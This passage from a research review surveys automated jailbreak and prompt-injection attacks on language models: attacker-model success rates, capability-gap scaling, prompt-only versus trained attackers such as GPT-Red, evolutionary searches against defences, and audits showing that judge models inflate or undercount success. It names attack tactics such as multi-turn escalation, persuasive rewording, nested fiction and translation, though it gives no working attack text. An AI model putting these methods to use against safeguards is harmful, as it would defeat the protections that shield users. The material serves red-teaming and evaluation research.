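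Each goal in the top row had 36 conversations in which to succeed. If each conversation had a 10% chance of success, independent of the others, the pooled rate would still be about 98%. The share of individual replies that scored 5 was much lower, ranging from 2.31% for goals about drugs to 7.89% for cybercrime. Even Qwen3's rate of 12.86% is pooled across nine targets.

The lower figures are also imprecise because there were only 70 goals. The August 2025 preprint by Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver gives 95% confidence intervals of 0.8% to 9.8% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 6.9% to 22.7% for Qwen3.

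Qwen3 failed mostly because of its own mistakes. It often revealed its plan to the target, although its instructions forbade this, and it frequently confused the two roles and began trying to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to stop once they had succeeded. R1 sometimes withdrew on ethical grounds, and Gemini would thank the target and make no further requests. Only Grok 3 Mini kept requesting more detail. Stopping early lowers a conversation's average harm score but not the success rate, because a single score of 5 counts as a success.

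Two controls test whether the conversations made the difference. In the first, Hagendorff and colleagues sent each goal straight to the targets. DeepSeek-V3 had the most scores of 5, on 4.28% of the goals, compared with 90% when the four attackers conversed with it. But this control compares a single direct request with forty turns of conversation. A better match would be forty automatic rewordings with no plan behind them. Sending the same request forty times would add little, because the experiment ran at temperature zero, which makes a model's replies nearly repeatable.

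For the second control, they gave the attacker's role to DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason before replying. Only four of 900 replies scored 5, and they conclude that advanced reasoning is essential. Judging by the table above, I would make a weaker claim. Qwen3 is a reasoning model, but the replies it drew averaged 0.55 for harm, compared with 0.885 for those V3 drew on its subset of the goals.

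The claim rests on one substitute attacker, so reasoning may help without being either necessary or enough.

The researchers wrote the attackers' system prompt after extensive pretesting. It included instructions for handling refusals and suggestions for persuading the target, and the attackers mostly used these suggestions. An attacker given only a brief instruction to jailbreak the target did not appear able to succeed. Extending conversations beyond ten turns did not improve the results.

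Prompting also helped the defence. With R1 attacking on ten of the goals, the researchers added a reminder to every incoming message, telling the target to refuse if the conversation had been moving toward harm. Five of 900 replies scored 5. It is not known how many ordinary requests such a reminder would block.

The three judges agreed only moderately on exact scores (a kappa of 0.516, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), but their average closely tracked the researchers' own scores on a sample of 100 replies. Neither check shows that the harmful instructions would work, and Hagendorff and colleagues say they could verify only some of them.

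### Giving every attack the same budget

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, ran five published conversational attacks twice each on 159 goals. The first run used the attack's original settings, with up to 50 exchanges per goal. The second allowed ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts.

With GPT-5 as the target, the success rate of X-Teaming, which plans many strategies in advance, fell from 56.6% to 31.8%. The rate for ActorBreaker, which can also switch to a new approach after a failure, fell from 35.2% to 15.1%. The rate for Crescendo, which follows one fixed strategy, barely changed, going from 24.1% to 24.8%. Some of the apparent advantage of the more elaborate attacks therefore came from making more attempts.

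Zhang and colleagues also swapped parts between the attacks. The part that writes the next message mattered most, while the rules for revising a refused message or deciding when to retry made a moderate difference. When they repeated whole attacks, random variation within Crescendo's single strategy eventually did about as well as X-Teaming's planned variety. This supports the view that much of PAIR's success comes from fresh attempts. But feedback still plays a part, because the two best message writers both based each message on the conversation so far.

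Equal budgets do not make targets equal. X-Teaming reached 81.76% of the goals on GPT-4o and 0.63%, a single goal, on Claude Haiku 4.5.

### Models released in 2026

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran PAIR and TAP on three recent Claude models from Anthropic, using 7,826 harmful goals. The attackers were open models that no longer refuse requests, which avoids the problem that GPT-3.5 had in PAIR. Five judge models from different companies reviewed each success flagged by the automatic scorer, and it counted only if at least four agreed.

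| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One persuasive rewrite, no feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| PAIR (part of the goals only) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| TAP, only where the target replied | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |

The panel upheld only 15.5% of the successes that the scorer had flagged for PAIR against Opus 4.8. Without the panel, PAIR's measured success rate would have been about 49% instead of 7.66%.

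These figures are far below the 90% that TAP reached on GPT-4, but the gap is a poor measure of progress. Franco used a stricter test of success, newer targets, different goals and a much smaller tree (three rounds and four surviving messages, instead of ten of each).

Fable 5's lead under TAP comes mostly from empty replies. It returned nothing to 44% of attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8, across the tree search and single rewrites combined. When Fable 5 did reply, TAP succeeded about as often as it did against Opus 4.8. An empty reply protects the public as well as a refusal does, but it doesn't show how the model would behave if it answered more often.

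Successes came early here as well, with about half of TAP's first successes against Fable 5 in the opening round. The full tree search did twelve times better than a single rewrite with no feedback on Fable 5, but only slightly better on Fable 5.1. Because TAP also makes more attempts, this comparison can't show how much of its advantage comes from feedback. Fable 5.1 looks weaker than Fable 5 overall, but Franco attacked it with a newer model and considers only the direction of the difference defensible.

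Other tests of current models found much higher success rates. *AMT-X* (2026) reports that an automated attack running over several turns succeeded in 97.6% to 100% of 42 attempts on six models. It produced fully usable instructions in 66.7% to 78.6% of attempts, depending on the run. All the runs followed the same script, so that 12-point spread is due to chance. Franco's 5% and this 100% come from tests that differ in their goals, search and, most importantly, what they count as success.

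Franco tested the models without a finished product's filters and monitoring, and these safeguards would lower the rates. A better attacker could raise them. In *GPT-Red* (2026), a trained attacker did better at prompt injection than both prompted frontier models and human testers.

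## Comparisons across attackers: stronger, trained and human

An attack's success rate depends on both the attacker and the target, so separating the attacker's skill from the target's weaknesses requires testing many pairs. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 combinations of 22 attackers and 29 targets to find out how well a model's general ability predicts the outcome.

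### The capability-gap curve

The attackers used four methods, PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and PAP, to pursue 50 harmful goals from HarmBench, a public test set. In Crescendo the attacker builds up to its request over several turns, and in PAP it rewords the request to make it more persuasive. A classifier that took no part in the attacks judged every reply, and a goal counted as reached if any of up to 25 attempts succeeded. For each pair of models, Panfilov and colleagues kept the best method's score.

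The researchers in this study supplied the attack tactics through prompts, but they had first fine-tuned the attackers' weights until the models stopped refusing, because safety-trained models usually refuse to help with red teaming. The results show how well these models attack after that fine-tuning. Someone who only prompts a public model may get much less effective attacks.

An attacker's average success rate across all targets rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam in many subjects. The rank correlation was above 0.84, where 1 would mean that both measures rank the attackers in the same order. More capable targets were also harder to break. The best attacker scored about 62% on the exam, and success rates fell quickly against targets that scored higher.

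To put both trends into one formula, Panfilov and colleagues needed a measure of the gap between two models. Subtracting one percentage from the other would treat a rise from 50% to 60% like a rise from 89% to 99%, although the latter eliminates most of the remaining errors. They used the logit instead, which is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for a score $p$. With $a$ for the attacker's exam score and $t$ for the target's, the gap is

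$$\delta=\operatorname{logit}(a)-\operatorname{logit}(t)$$

and they fitted a straight line to the logit of the success rate:

$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{success rate})=k\delta+b$$

Converted back to percentages, the line becomes an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. The median curve over the targets has $k=1.73$ and $b=-0.79$, so an attacker facing a target of equal ability should reach about 31% of the goals. The formula gives the following predictions for the best attacker in the study and for an attacker with a score of 89.8%, the figure that Panfilov and colleagues assumed for a human tester:

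| Target's exam score | Attacker at 62% | Attacker at 89.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 31% | 89% |
| 75% | 14% | 75% |
| 85% | 5% | 49% |
| 90% | 2% | 30% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 11% |

The right-hand column is the basis for their forecast that human red teaming will become less effective as models overtake people. It is much weaker evidence than the left-hand one, because no human attacked anything in this study. The forecast assumes that an exam score measures a person's skill at jailbreaking and that this skill stays constant, but people learn and can reuse a trick that worked on one goal for the next. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge this. They also found that better attack methods shift the curve, so a new method could make the forecast wrong even if the models stay the same.

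Each target's own curve can show only that stronger attackers do better against it, because $t$ is constant for a single target and $-k\operatorname{logit}(t)$ is part of the intercept. Evidence that the gap matters, and not just the attacker's ability, has to come from different targets falling on the same curve.

The curve for the Qwen2.5 family closely predicted attack success against closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI that were not used to fit it. However, these models were all more capable than every attacker, so they test only the lower end of the curve.

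Four early Llama models (Llama 3 8B and the three sizes of Llama 2) were much harder to break than their exam scores predicted, even for far stronger attackers. Panfilov and colleagues left them out of the median curve and suspect that the models' safety training explains the difference. Llama 2 is known for refusing even some harmless requests, and Llama 3 8B appears to have been trained on attacks. Later Llama models followed the general trend.

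Newer models tend to be more capable and also to have had more safety training, so it is hard to tell from a comparison between targets which of the two protects them. Hagendorff and colleagues found that attacks reached 90% of their goals against DeepSeek-V3 but under 3% against Claude 4 Sonnet, which suggests that safety training can matter far more than capability. On the median curve, capability alone would produce that gap only if one target scored about 75% on the exam and the other 99%, and these two models' scores are much closer than that.

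The part about attackers is better supported, since it holds with the target fixed. It implies that a system that resists today's open models may fail when someone releases a stronger one, even though the system hasn't changed. Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting deployed systems after each such release.

They also found that an attacker's success correlated most strongly with its scores on the social-science parts of the exam, such as psychology, and less with its scores on science and engineering. They speculate that attacking draws on persuasion. But the difference between the correlations is weak evidence for that, because capable models do well in nearly every subject.

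In another experiment with PAIR, the researchers kept the same attacker but changed the model that scores the replies during the attack. A better scorer picked out the most promising message more reliably, but the share of goals reached within 25 attempts hardly changed. More accurate scores apparently did not lead these attackers to write better messages, though the attackers could still have learned from the target's replies, which they saw in every version.

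### A small attacker that beat a large one

Attacks can also target failures other than jailbreaking. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026) had models attack faithfulness, which is whether an answer sticks to a passage the target model has been given. The attacker read the passage and wrote a question intended to draw out an unsupported answer, for instance by including a false assumption. It was not shown the reply and had only one attempt.

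Nobody fine-tuned these attackers, so the study is prompt-only throughout. Each attacker put 1,500 questions to each of two targets. The table shows how often three judge models, voting by majority, found the answer unfaithful:

| Attacker | Against Llama 3.1 8B | Against Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.47% | 1.67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.20% | 2.93% |
| Qwen2 7B | 4.93% | 4.33% |
| Qwen2 72B | 6.67% | 7.33% |
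| Phi-3.5-mini | 10.27% | 13.00% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 7.47% | 6.67% |

Phi-3.5-mini is a small model, but it was a better attacker than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2, and nearly twice as successful against the larger target. Alotaibi and colleagues suggest that a model's design matters more than its size, although they note that the families also differ in training data and safety tuning. Within the Llama and Qwen families, the larger model was the better attacker, which is consistent with the capability-gap curve, so most of the conflict with the curve comes from Phi-3.5-mini.

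That one result depends on an unreliable jury. Alotaibi and colleagues compared its verdicts with GPT-4o's and got an F1 score of 0.325. (F1 combines the share of flagged answers that were bad with the share of bad answers that the jury flagged, and 1 is perfect.) They also report accuracy above 93%, but a judge that approved everything would do about as well, because only about one answer in twenty is bad. Individual judges' estimates of the failure rate for the same answers ranged from 0.15% to 18.72%.

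With a jury like this, it is unclear whether Phi-3.5-mini was good at misleading the targets or wrote muddled questions whose answers confused the judges. One of the researchers read about 100 outputs from each experiment as a sanity check, but followed no fixed procedure, so the question remains open.

The results for the targets are a more interesting challenge to the curve. The 70B model is clearly more capable than the 8B model, yet the jury found both unfaithful about equally often, at roughly 5.5%. More capable models may be better at recognising what an attacker wants, which helps them resist jailbreaks, but noticing a false assumption in an innocent-looking question is a different skill. The curve describes attacks on refusals, and this study gives some reason to test it on other failures before extending it to them.

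### A prompted search against five hundred people

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used real human testers rather than an assumed one. It tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Its attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The methods included reinforcement learning, but one of the automated attackers kept its weights fixed.

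That attacker is an evolutionary search:

1. A program selects some earlier attempts from a collection and shows them to a frozen Gemini 2.5 Pro, along with what happened to each.
2. Gemini writes eight new versions.
3. The program tries them on the target, and a critic model scores the results from 1 to 10.
4. The best and most varied attempts go into the collection, and the cycle repeats for up to 800 queries.

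The tests were prompt injections from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which the target is an assistant with tools such as email and a calendar. AgentDojo also supplies a standard attack text, which allows a comparison between a fixed test and a search:

| Target | Fixed text | Prompted search | Median queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with the PIGuard filter | 0% | 71% | 46 |
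| Meta SecAlign 70B (trained to resist injections) | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting (which marks which text to trust) | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |

An evaluator who had only the fixed text would have reported that GPT-5 Mini was completely secure. A frozen attacker was enough to prove otherwise, usually within a hundred queries. (Like PAIR's averages, the medians leave out the failures.)

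The search also succeeded more often when the attacker had more information about the defence. MELON, another of the defences, runs the assistant twice and looks for suspicious actions that occur both times. Against Llama 3.3 70B with MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time without details of how the defence worked, and 95% when Nasr and colleagues provided full details. They changed the attacker's input and did not train anything.

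The human attacks came from a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants and the search attempted the same 29 scenarios. In each scenario, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

People's better results may partly reflect their larger number of attempts. Up to several hundred people worked on each scenario, but the search ran only once, which gave the people a best-of-N advantage. Nasr and colleagues note this and add that the search's results varied so much between runs that restarting it several times would probably help it a lot.

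A comparison with individuals is fairer. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, which succeeded on 69% and beat the other two people. This comparison is still rough, because the participants put more effort into some scenarios than others. People as a group also needed fewer queries than the search, which had a budget of 800 queries.

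In the challenge that used Spotlighting, fewer than 1% of the human submissions against GPT-5 Mini worked, because many participants were inexperienced or sent the same thing repeatedly. Human testers in the same competition can therefore look very weak when judged by submission, slightly better than a prompted model when judged by the best individual, or unbeatable when judged as a group.

Nasr and colleagues ran their trained attacker and the search on separate sets of defences, so their results can't show what training would have added.

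### The same model before and after attack training

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* comes closest to isolating the effect of training. OpenAI started with the weights of GPT-5.5 and trained the attacker against a varied group of defenders that were learning at the same time. This took about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Frozen GPT-5.5 is so very nearly the same attacker without the attack training that comparing the two mostly shows the effect of that training.

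One experiment used scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition held in late 2025. The researchers removed the text that human competitors had planted and had each model write a replacement to attack GPT-5.1. When GPT-5.5 wrote a single attack without access to the target, it did about as well on average as the human competitors. It did considerably better when it could test drafts on the target first, and GPT-Red did better still. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human testers in 13%.

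That gap overstates the effect of training. Part of it comes from being able to test drafts, which also helped the frozen model. The human figure is an average, and the AgentDojo competition showed that an average can be far below a group's combined result. *GPT-Red* cautions that people may find kinds of attack that the model would not.

The fair way to measure the effect of training is to compare the two models when both could query the target. GPT-Red tended to use more queries, but it also succeeded more often at the same number of queries, so training did more than make the attacker persistent.

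OpenAI also ran the control that the PAIR and TAP experiments lacked, comparing $N$ independent attempts with $N$ sequential attempts in which the attacker could see how earlier ones had gone. The attacker, a frozen model with no training to refuse, tried to make a GPT-5-series target break its developer's instructions, such as an instruction never to reveal a PIN. The sequential attempts succeeded more often with the same number of queries, and their advantage grew as that number increased.

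This is the most direct evidence so far that a frozen attacker learns something useful within its context window. It fits less well with the PAIR experiment in which better scores made no difference, but OpenAI's attacker was much more capable than the two small models in that experiment and could make many more attempts in a single session. The tool that queries the target can also return comments from judge models and the probabilities the target assigned to its words, whereas an outsider attacking a public chatbot would usually get only the reply.

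In a smaller experiment, the frozen GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red each tried to extract private data from a coding assistant based on GPT-5.4 mini, in ten scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. Both attackers could choose the order of the scenarios and use what they learned in one in the next. They made similar progress per unit of computation on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks.

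With only ten scenarios and three runs per attacker, it is hard to know exactly where that limit lies. But the pattern makes sense, because a general-purpose model can already produce an attack that works on an easy task. A hard task requires an approach that such a model would rarely produce, and training makes those approaches more common. According to *GPT-Red*, the more intricate attacks appeared only late in training.

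Prompting a model to attack a system will often be enough to show whether the system has any serious weakness. There is more reason to train an attacker when prompted ones have stopped finding anything, because they may have missed weaknesses that a better attacker would find.

### When training only matches prompting

Training doesn't guarantee a better attacker. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* describes a far smaller effort, in which attackers with 7 or 8 billion weights trained for at most 48 hours on 16 graphics processors. The researchers then compared them with PAIR and TAP on HarmBench goals. For each goal, the trained attacker wrote ten messages without seeing any replies, and the goal counted as reached if one of them worked:

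| Target | PAIR | TAP | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.0% | 48.8% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.5% | 49.0% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B after joint training | 7.2% | 10.0% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after joint training | 9.1% | 12.8% | 9.7% |

The trained attacker did better than the other two methods on the original Qwen model and worse on the original Llama. After the targets had trained alongside their attackers, the three methods scored within a few points of one another.

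The trained attacker did about as well as PAIR and TAP even though, unlike them, it wrote all its messages without seeing the target's replies. In effect, training replaced the search, so these results don't show that the training was useless. The researchers did not test the trained attacker with a search added, the combination that made GPT-Red strong. Still, an outsider who wants to test a few models would have gotten a similar answer from PAIR or TAP without any training.

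Training can also narrow an attacker, as it did when Perez and colleagues' attacker kept returning to one question. OpenAI similarly found that attackers trained against a target that was not also learning got better mainly at beating that target, did worse against others, and were more likely to settle on a single style of attack. Training against many different defenders helped. When an early version of GPT-Red trained against nine defenders, its successful attacks on one often failed on another, which suggests that it was tailoring its attacks to each defender.

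Panfilov and colleagues mention earlier findings that attackers trained to break one target often do poorly against newer ones. Anyone who relies on a trained attacker may therefore have to keep retraining it. A prompted attacker avoids this risk because it has never specialised, and it improves whenever someone substitutes a better general-purpose model.

### Attackers as training partners

Developers want attackers partly to find weaknesses and partly to supply training material for the defender. For the second purpose, a nearly fixed attacker goes a long way. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, the researchers repeated the training of Qwen2.5 7B with an attacker that learned only to produce correctly formatted output and never got better at jailbreaking. They then tested the defender on three sets of ready-made attacks:

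| Test set | Original model | Trained with a fixed attacker | Trained with a learning attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 31.6% | 5.1% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 16.6% | 8.5% |
| DAN | 36.3% | 15.0% | 10.3% |

Most of the improvement came with the fixed attacker. The learning attacker halved the remaining failures on WildJailbreak but made almost no difference on HarmBench. Learning attackers also helped more in OpenAI's comparison, where defenders trained against them became robust faster and ended up more robust than defenders trained against frozen attackers, whether or not the frozen attackers had access to the target.

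OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red then attacked the finished model in the competition scenarios, its average success rate was below 4%. GPT-5.6 also withstood all of the human competitors' original attacks, although one was mistakenly graded as a success.

Neither result shows how GPT-5.6 would do against a new attacker. It had trained on attacks from GPT-Red, so it may have learned to resist GPT-Red in particular. The human attacks were fixed texts written against earlier models. GPT-5 Mini also resisted a fixed text every time, but a prompted search then beat it in 75% of cases. A similar search aimed at GPT-5.6, or a new group of people trying to break it, would better test whether its robustness extends beyond the attacks OpenAI already had.

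## Audits of the judges that count successful attacks

The success rates reported for PAIR, TAP and most other automated attacks depend on another program's judgment of which attempts succeeded. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) and found that 39 used a safety classifier, 35 a prompted language model and 14 a list of refusal phrases, often in combination. Only 13 used human annotators. Twenty-three papers did not define harm, and 18 left the definition to the judge model.

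Several groups had people relabel judges' verdicts in 2026, with results that look contradictory at first.

### How a judge's errors change the rate

A judge can miss a harmful reply or flag a harmless one. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful replies it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless replies it flags. If a share $a$ of all replies is really harmful, the judge will report

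$$\text{observed rate} = \text{TPR}\cdot a + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-a)$$

Suppose $a$ is 10%, the TPR is 90% and the FPR is 16%. Of 1,000 replies, 100 are harmful, and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags 144 of the 900 harmless ones. The reported rate is 23.4%, more than twice the true rate, and the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are harmful, is only 38%.

Those error rates are made up, but two studies measured real ones. In *ATTCK-R* (2026), a check on 279 labelled conversations gave an FPR of about 12% and a TPR of about 85%. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a check on 400 examples gave 2.3% and 76.4%. The formula turns each pair into an observed rate:

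| True rate | TPR 90%, FPR 16% | TPR 85%, FPR 12% | TPR 76.4%, FPR 2.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7% | 12.7% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 23.4% | 19.3% | 9.7% |
| 50% | 53.0% | 48.5% | 39.4% |

False positives distort the measured success rate most when the true rate is low, because there are more harmless replies to misjudge. The rates are therefore most exaggerated for the most resistant models. Even the careful judge in the last column triples a true rate of 1%, though it underestimates a true rate of 50% by more than ten percentage points.

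*ATTCK-R* reports a measurement error of about 2.5 percentage points. The formula gives an error that small only if the true attack success rate is between about 35% and 54%. At a true rate of 10%, the error is more than nine points.

Anyone who knows both error rates can solve the formula for $a$ and correct the result, but the error rates have to hold for the particular target and attack. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both fail half the time and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The measured failure rates are 46% for the first system, where the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16%, and 60% for the second, where it has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%. The paper also cites a real case in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe reply for harm, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

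### Stopping at the first positive

Most automated attacks stop working on a goal once the judge flags a reply. Suppose the target never produces anything harmful, and the judge wrongly flags 2% of its replies. Over 90 attempts, the most that PAIR makes per goal, the chance of at least one false success is

$$1-0.98^{90}\approx 84\%$$

So a perfectly safe model could get a success rate of 84% from a judge that is right about 98% of its replies.

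This assumes that the judge's errors are independent, which they generally aren't. A judge may misread one type of refusal every time and never misread another. If all the errors fell on the same 2% of goals, the false success rate would stay at 2% however many attempts the attacker made. PAIR's judge had an FPR of 7% in a test but flagged none of Claude-2's replies, so errors can be very unevenly spread. The 84% shows how high the false success rate could get and isn't a correction to subtract from a published result. But a search like TAP's favours replies that the judge overrates, so false successes could also build up faster than they would with independent errors.

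Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that repeating requests can raise the measured success rate even without an attack. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without using any attack. With one reply per request, the success rate was zero under all three of their judges. With a hundred replies per request, it was 100% using a list of refusal phrases, 80% using a trained classifier and 50% using Qwen3, a language model that followed written scoring instructions. From their own informal reading, they estimated a rate of about 42%. Some of the flagged replies were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

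More than half of the 100% is therefore judge error. If the informal reading is roughly right, the remaining 42% is a real weakness that someone who saw only a single refusal would have missed.

### What people found among the flagged replies

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes a much larger audit. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models, including PAIR and a best-of-N attack that sends a request up to 10,000 times with random changes to its characters. A judge called StrongREJECT screened the output, and people then rated 6,642 of the replies it had flagged. (The paper also gives this number as 6,442, but its two batches of labels add up to 6,642.) The raters counted a reply as harmful if it complied at least partly, even if its instructions would not have worked.

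The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, where guessing would be right half the time. The judges did little better. The HarmBench classifier, for example, correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to plain requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's. Moving the threshold for harm would not have made the judges reliable. On Llama's replies, the chance that JailJudge scored a harmful reply above a harmless one ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the attack.

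The paper attributes this to differences between the replies used to validate judges and the replies that attacks produce:

- **Attack shift:** attacks can distort a model's output, so even a harmful reply may look unlike the examples the judge learned from.
- **Model shift:** each target has its own style, and a judge validated on one model may misread another.
- **Data shift:** some subjects are harder to judge, such as subtle propaganda compared with explicit violence.

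These effects interact, so a single penalty for each attack can't be applied to every model. A vote among judges doesn't solve the problem either. For some requests, nearly all the judges agreed on the wrong verdict. One judge was right on only 17% of the replies that all the others had misjudged.

To estimate the effect on published results, the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision. In the earlier example, 23.4% times 38% gives 9%, the share of replies that are both flagged and harmful. This is below the true 10% because the correction ignores harmful replies that the judge missed. In one comparison, the best-of-N attack had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. Best-of-N makes thousands of attempts, and each one could produce a false positive.

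StrongREJECT's overall precision is unclear. The paper calls the split between harmful and harmless replies fairly balanced, but it lists 1,437 harmful replies and 5,205 harmless ones, and the percentages given for them seem to be swapped.

*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) deals with the judge's false positives mainly by continuing the attack after the first flagged reply and collecting several per goal. If the judge's precision is 30% and its errors are independent, one flagged reply means a 30% chance that the target really failed, while five mean an 83% chance ($1-0.7^5$) that at least one failure is real. The paper uses this calculation to correct the result for each goal, based on its number of flagged replies.

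The remedy has a weakness, because precision is an average over many goals. If the target never fails on a particular goal, all five flagged replies are false positives, but the formula still gives 83%. Collecting several positives is more useful if a person then reads them.

### The same replies under different judges

A cheaper kind of audit keeps the replies fixed and changes the judge. Nguyen and colleagues did this for eight attacks on three open models. The table averages four of the attacks over the three models:

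| Attack | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Qwen3 with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into a less common language | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR, at most nine messages per goal | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| PAP (persuasive rewording) | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranks first among the eight attacks under two of the judges and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues found that 31 of 50 final replies from one model, Vicuna, merely translated the request back into English. Such replies contain neither a refusal nor anything harmful.

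The classifier passes far more translation attacks than Qwen3 does but no DeepInception ones, so it isn't simply stricter or more lenient. The last column isn't a reliable reference either, because nobody checked Qwen3's verdicts against independent human labels. Qwen3 also wrote PAP's messages and guided PAIR's search, which may have helped those two attacks.

The choice of judge can also change which model looks safer. Wan and colleagues applied eight judges to 1,040 replies from two Llama models under GCG, an attack that uses the model's weights to search for strings of tokens. One of the researchers labelled all the replies and found almost no difference, with 4.2% harmful for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 3.5% for Llama 2 and 7.7% for Llama 3, which makes Llama 3 look less safe. The HarmBench classifier flagged 4.4% and 1.9%, which makes Llama 3 look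 safer, though that gap could be due to chance.

The researchers traced both gaps to particular errors. The moderation tool flagged 32 replies from Llama 3 that were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The HarmBench classifier missed 14 replies in which Llama 3 wrote misinformation such as fake news or fake reviews. Even with a single judge that scored replies from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or higher counted as successes and 1.3% if only a 5 did.

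Judges can also undercount successful attacks. *TRAP* (Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) compared nine judges with the majority view of three annotators, who found 45.8% of the replies harmful. The judging rules published with PAIR and TAP, run on GPT-4, flagged only 34.2% and 29.2%. The accuracy reported for PAIR's rule implies that it missed about three in ten harmful replies and wrongly flagged about one in twenty harmless ones. By contrast, a rule that checks for refusal phrases flagged 79.2% of the replies as harmful.

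Prompted judges may also vary widely in how many harmful replies they miss. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested three on 596 human-labelled replies. Across the three judges, 81% to 94% of flagged replies were harmful, but the share of harmful replies caught ranged from 6% to 65%.

The problem extends to tools that companies use to check their own systems. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) studied Garak, an open-source program that sends a model ready-made attacks and judges most replies by fixed rules. They had a language model judge the same replies in place of the rules. The language model judge and the rules disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on 97% in one category.

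Erez and colleagues checked the rules and the language model against GPT-5.2, which had matched one human annotator on 93% of 200 replies. The rules agreed with this reference 72% of the time and the language model 89%, though the rules did better in four of the 22 categories.

### When two rates can be compared

Even with a perfect judge, some attack success rates would not be comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing them. The rates must estimate the same kind of quantity (conceptual coherence), and each must measure that quantity well enough (measurement validity). They say that breaking the first condition is like comparing two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one.

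Their main example is a study that reported success rates of 89% for a new attack and 31% for GCG. The new attack had 392 replies per goal to choose from and GCG had one, so the two rates aren't comparable. Hagendorff and colleagues' pooled rate of 97% likewise isn't comparable to a rate for single conversations.

Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how often repetition alone would succeed. They took 160 requests from a published comparison of 17 jailbreak methods and sent each one, unmodified, to Llama 2 7B 50 times at a setting that makes replies vary a lot. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 methods reached 88% on that model under a different judge, and most stayed below 60%. The published baseline for the unmodified requests, 31%, was based on only one try per request.

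Many of those requests weren't very harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten that were supposed to violate OpenAI's rules on political activity, and judged that only one clearly did and two clearly did not. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence that a model is unsafe, even if the judge correctly labels the responses as compliant.

Changing how many attempts each attack gets can also reverse the ranking. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat DeepInception by 64% to 32%, but it ran five separate searches while DeepInception got a single reply. With at most five replies each, DeepInception won by 66% to 16%. The second comparison isn't perfectly fair either, because the rewriting attack was cut from five starting points to one and lost most of its attempts.

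### Why other checks find 95% agreement

Several 2026 studies that checked their own judges got much more reassuring results. In *RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026), two people scored 100 replies, and one agreed with the judge on 95 of them and the other on 96. *SynChain* (2026) reports 96% agreement on 100 records of what an AI agent did under attack, and *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports 96% on 100 replies. *DoubtProbe* (2026) reports 98.3%.

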